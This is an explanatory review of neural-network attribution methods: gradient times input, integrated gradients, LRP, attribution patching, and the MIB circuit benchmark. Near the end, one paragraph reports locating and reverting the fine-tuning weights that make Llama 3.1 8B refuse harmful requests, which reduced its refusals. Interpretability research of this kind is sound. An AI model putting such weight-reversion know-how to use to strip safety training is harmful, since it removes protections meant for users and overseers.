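The experiment shows that a recognisable object in a map multiplied by the input is poor evidence that the network has learned anything. It does not show that multiplying is wrong, since a correct map of contributions can resemble the photograph, as it did for the network that outputs average brightness.

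### Disputes over the randomisation test

A method can pass the randomisation test without explaining anything. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated their four similarity measures by comparing a gradient map with random noise, and the similarity was about 0.0003 on two of them. A method that didn't use the network and output new random noise each time would therefore pass almost perfectly.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. The group included several of LRP's developers, whose method had often done badly on such tests. They also argued that a correct explanation shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random, because the lower layers still respond to the image as before, and a strongly active channel will probably still contribute a lot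 to the random layers above it.

Suppose an output adds two channels with activations of 10 and 1, each multiplied by a random weight from the same normal distribution. The first channel's contribution is larger in magnitude in 94% of cases. A method that multiplies by activations should therefore give attributions of similar magnitude before and after randomising the weights.

This argument is not a defense of guided backpropagation or the LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that both methods' maps also hardly change when the user asks about a different class, a test that leaves the network unchanged.

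Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, so that noisy methods no longer gain an advantage. Another drops the similarity measures and checks whether the map becomes more complex after the whole network is randomized. The revised test can still detect methods whose maps don't depend on the network, but it is a weak basis for ranking the methods that pass.

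### Synthetic data with known effects

In most datasets, nobody knows the true contribution of a feature. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, avoided this by generating tables from a formula:

Y = β₀ + β₁·g(X₁) + β₂·g(X₂) + … + noise

The function g sets the shape of the effect (linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous), and each β sets its strength. A feature's true contribution in one row of the table is β·g(X). Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks for each setting with 12 features. For each feature, they calculated the correlation between true contributions and attributions over 1,000 test rows.

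The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did badly whatever the shape of the effect. With a linear effect, for example, the slope is the same in every row, so it can't reflect how the feature's contribution changes with its value. On binary features, the correlations were even negative. Koenen and Wright suspect that the network's curve behaves oddly around 0 and 1, the only two values those features took in the training data.

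Gradient times input did almost as well as the more elaborate methods on linear effects. On non-linear effects it became less accurate and less consistent, especially when the data were not centred on zero. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT handled non-linear effects well when the baseline was each feature's average, but the alpha-beta rule of LRP performed close to chance. Multiplying by the input was therefore enough for linear effects, but non-linear effects also required a better slope than the local gradient.

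Koenen and Wright then tested the same methods on 20 generated features, only ten of which affected the outcome. They checked whether the ten features each method ranked highest, ignoring signs, were the right ones. This changed the ranking of the methods. The plain gradient was almost perfect for linear and categorical features, even with little training data. Both the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did very well on non-linear effects, but SmoothGrad did poorly on categorical features, probably because the noise was too large for them. Gradient times input was generally worse, and integrated gradients with a single baseline had clear weaknesses.

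Multiplying by the input can misrank features here because an important feature can have a value close to the baseline. Suppose the important feature has a slope of 1 and its values follow a standard normal distribution. An irrelevant feature has a slope of 0.05, left over from imperfect training, and a value of 2, so its attribution is 0.1. The important feature's value lies within 0.1 of zero in about 8% of rows, and in those rows gradient times input ranks it below the irrelevant one. The plain gradient ranks the two correctly in every row.

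Methods that average over many baselines reduced this problem. The best method overall was DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule, averaged over baselines drawn from the data. For non-linear effects and large training sets, methods that average over baselines even did better than the gradient and SmoothGrad.

Koenen and Wright conclude that most disagreement between methods comes from different baselines, not from differences in quality. Their evidence supports this for centred data, where nearly all the methods that multiply gave proportional attributions. However, their formula has no interactions between features, so the simulations don't test how a method divides a joint effect, which is where the methods disagreed on the product function. In a sum of separate functions, integrated gradients gives each feature exactly the change in its own function, so the method's high scores were partly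 guaranteed if the network had learned the formula. The simulations also used only fully connected networks and uncorrelated features.

### A chaotic system with known equations

The Lorenz-63 study by Higgs and colleagues, from August 2026, does include interactions. One of the system's three equations is

dy/dt = x·(28 - z) - y

The equation contains the product x·z, so the slope of y's rate of change with respect to x is 28 - z, which depends on the state. Combining these slopes over 25 small time steps gives nine exact slopes, one for each pair of starting variable and forecast variable.

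The researchers trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to make the same forecast, and it reached an R² of 0.9999. They then built three references by applying the formulas of three attribution methods to the exact slopes instead of the network's. The reference for the saliency map is the slopes themselves. The one for gradient times input multiplies the slopes by the state, and the one for integrated gradients averages them along a path from a baseline and multiplies the average by the distance from that baseline.

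They compared seven methods with all three references at 500 points on the attractor. The correlations in the table leave out the LRP variant that discards negative contributions.

| Comparison | Share of signs that agree | Correlation of magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Method with the reference for its own family | 90–100% | 0.86–0.99 |
| Method with the reference for another family | 65–76% | 0.19–0.33 |

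The magnitudes separate the families much more clearly than the signs do. Sign agreement is a weak test in this system because multiplying by the state leaves about two thirds of the signs unchanged: z is always positive, and x and y are each positive about half the time.

The saliency map and gradient times input use the same slopes from the same network, so multiplying by the input is enough to put them in different families. The effect of averaging is harder to isolate because the researchers used the average state as the baseline for integrated gradients, while gradient times input always measures from zero. In the system's original coordinates, these two methods therefore differ in baseline as well as slopes.

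Changing the rule in a single layer could also weaken the agreement within a family. Gradient times input had a signed correlation of 0.95 with two LRP variants that keep negative contributions, but 0.68 with a variant that applied the positive-only rule in the penultimate layer and the epsilon rule everywhere else.

The high scores in the first row of the table partly follow from the experiment's design. If a network has learned the right slopes, a formula applied to them should give the same result as when it is applied to the true slopes. The first row therefore tests whether the network learned those slopes.

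By that measure, the network learned the slopes best in the unstable region between the two lobes, where small errors grow quickly in some directions. For six of the seven methods, attribution error fell as the stretching became more uneven (rank correlations between -0.46 and -0.80), while forecast error rose slightly. Inside the lobes, errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well with the wrong slopes. Poor agreement there may reflect what the network learned rather than a fault in the attribution method.

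### Attribution patching in language models

Researchers who study language models often want to know which internal units produced an answer, rather than which words in the prompt did. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one important detail, such as whose name comes first in a sentence. The model gives one answer to the base prompt b and another to the source prompt s. The output score is the model's preference for the base answer over the source answer.

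The direct way to test a unit is patching. The researcher replaces the unit's activation on the base prompt with its activation on the source prompt, finishes the run and records the change in the score. This takes a separate run for each unit, and a large model has a great many. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from one backward pass:

score of unit h = (h(b) - h(s)) · ∂f/∂h, with the slope taken on the base prompt

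Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is equivalent to gradient times input. The difference in hidden activations replaces the input, so the unit's activation on the source prompt is the baseline. A baseline is also easier to choose here than for a photograph, because the researcher can use a second prompt that differs only in the detail of interest.

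If we treat the inputs of the two worked functions as hidden units, with (0, 0) as the activations on the source prompt, the functions show when the estimate is accurate.

| Function | Effect of patching each unit alone | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product function at (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Saturating network at (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |

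On the product function, attribution patching is exact. It counts the output twice, which breaks completeness but is correct here because patching either unit alone removes the whole output. On the saturating network, attribution patching misses the first unit's effect because the slope is zero. Integrated gradients detects that effect but overstates it, because it divides the change from patching both units together.

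Several methods keep the activation difference and change only the slope:

| Method | Slope | Backward passes per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | On the base prompt | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Average at 5, 10 or 30 points between the prompts | 5, 10 or 30 |
| Expected gradients | At one random point between the prompts | 1 |
| AttnLRP | On the base prompt, with LRP rules for activations, normalisation and products | 1 |
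| GIM | On the base prompt, with similar rules and a softened softmax | 1 |

GIM targets saturation in the attention layers. When one token receives nearly all the attention, small changes in the attention scores hardly affect the weights, so the slope is close to zero. GIM keeps the original weights on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it uses the slopes of a softmax with a temperature of 2. For two tokens whose scores differ by 4, this raises the slope from 0.018 to 0.052.

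Common software for integrated gradients on hidden units also uses a shortcut, averaging the slopes between the two prompts and multiplying by the unit's total change. The correct formula, conductance, multiplies each slope by the unit's change at that step. The difference matters if the unit changes unevenly, but Arora and colleagues found that the two versions agreed strongly in practice.

### Results on the MIB benchmark

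The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) tests such scores by using them to build circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model that should be enough to produce a behaviour. The test keeps the highest-scoring components' activations from the base prompt and patches all the others from the source prompt. If the ranking is good, the model still prefers the base answer. The benchmark has 12 combinations of task and model, with tasks that include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out who received an object in a story, and models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

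The main measure, CPR, is the area under a curve that shows how much of the full model's preference for an answer the circuit keeps as it grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1, because removing components that oppose an answer can make the preference for it stronger than in the full model.

Arora and colleagues tuned the gradient-based methods and compared them with their own, Matryoshka attribution, which learns a ranking by training. Each training step picks a random circuit size, partially patches the lower-ranked components and adjusts the ranking to preserve the base answer. On the official leaderboard, which scores connections between components on a secret test set, it averaged 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. When the methods ranked whole components instead, Matryoshka attribution beat every other method they tested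 by a statistically significant margin.

Among the methods that need less compute, expected gradients and AttnLRP both performed well, and their rankings resembled those from patching each component directly and from the learned method. Expected gradients averages gradients between the prompts, while AttnLRP replaces them, so the results support changing the ordinary gradient but don't show that either change is always better. The rankings from the weaker gradient-based methods differed from the learned ranking mainly on the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and much less on the attention heads.

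CPR gives little information about small circuits because 80% of the range it covers lies above a circuit size of 20%. Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and counts how often the model still prefers the base answer. Integrated gradients scored slightly better on compactness than the standard version of their method for some types of component. They consider attribution patching a weak baseline for compactness, and note that two older learning methods, trained for a single circuit size, did even worse.

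With ordinary gradient descent, the learned method's first update is on average proportional to a weighted version of integrated gradients, minus the average over all components. A point a fraction t of the way between the prompts gets a weight of 6t·(1 - t), which is greatest halfway, whereas standard integrated gradients weights all points equally. Later updates also depend on which components the method has already started to patch. The large gain over gradient-based scores therefore probably comes from learning which components work together, which one score per component computed in advance can't fully capture.

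A second experiment applied the comparison to weights. To find which changes during fine-tuning make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests, the researchers restored 1% of the weights to their earlier values. Restoring the weights selected by expected gradients reduced refusals but also damaged other abilities, lowering an instruction-following score from 74.7 to 47.5. Restoring those selected by the learned ranking reduced refusals further, with a score of 71.7.

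### Which choice each experiment favours

None of these experiments varies the order of the derivatives while keeping everything else the same. The closest is the earlier test on artificial data with known interactions, where Janizek and colleagues found that second derivatives along a path identified interacting feature pairs that the Hessian at the input missed. Whether to multiply by the input and which slope to use depend on the question being asked.

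| Experiment | Question | Choice it tests | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n, single features (Ancona and colleagues) | How much does the output fall without this feature? | Slope | Averaging while only that feature changes |
| Sensitivity-n, large sets (Ancona and colleagues) | How much does the output fall without all these features? | Slope | Averages from a baseline, or ratios and difference quotients |
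| Random weights (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*) | Can a viewer tell a trained network from a random one? | Multiplication | No multiplication, or keeping the signs |
| Synthetic data, contributions (Koenen and Wright) | How does a feature's contribution vary between cases? | Multiplication and slope | Multiplication, plus an average slope or difference quotient for non-linear effects |
| Synthetic data, relevance (Koenen and Wright) | Does the feature matter at all? | Multiplication and baseline | No multiplication, or many baselines |
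| Lorenz-63 (Higgs and colleagues) | How sensitive is the forecast to a variable, or how much does the variable contribute? | Multiplication | No multiplication for sensitivity, multiplication for contribution |
| MIB (Arora and colleagues) | Which internal components are enough to produce an answer? | Slope | Averaged or replaced slopes, with a learned ranking ahead of both on CPR |
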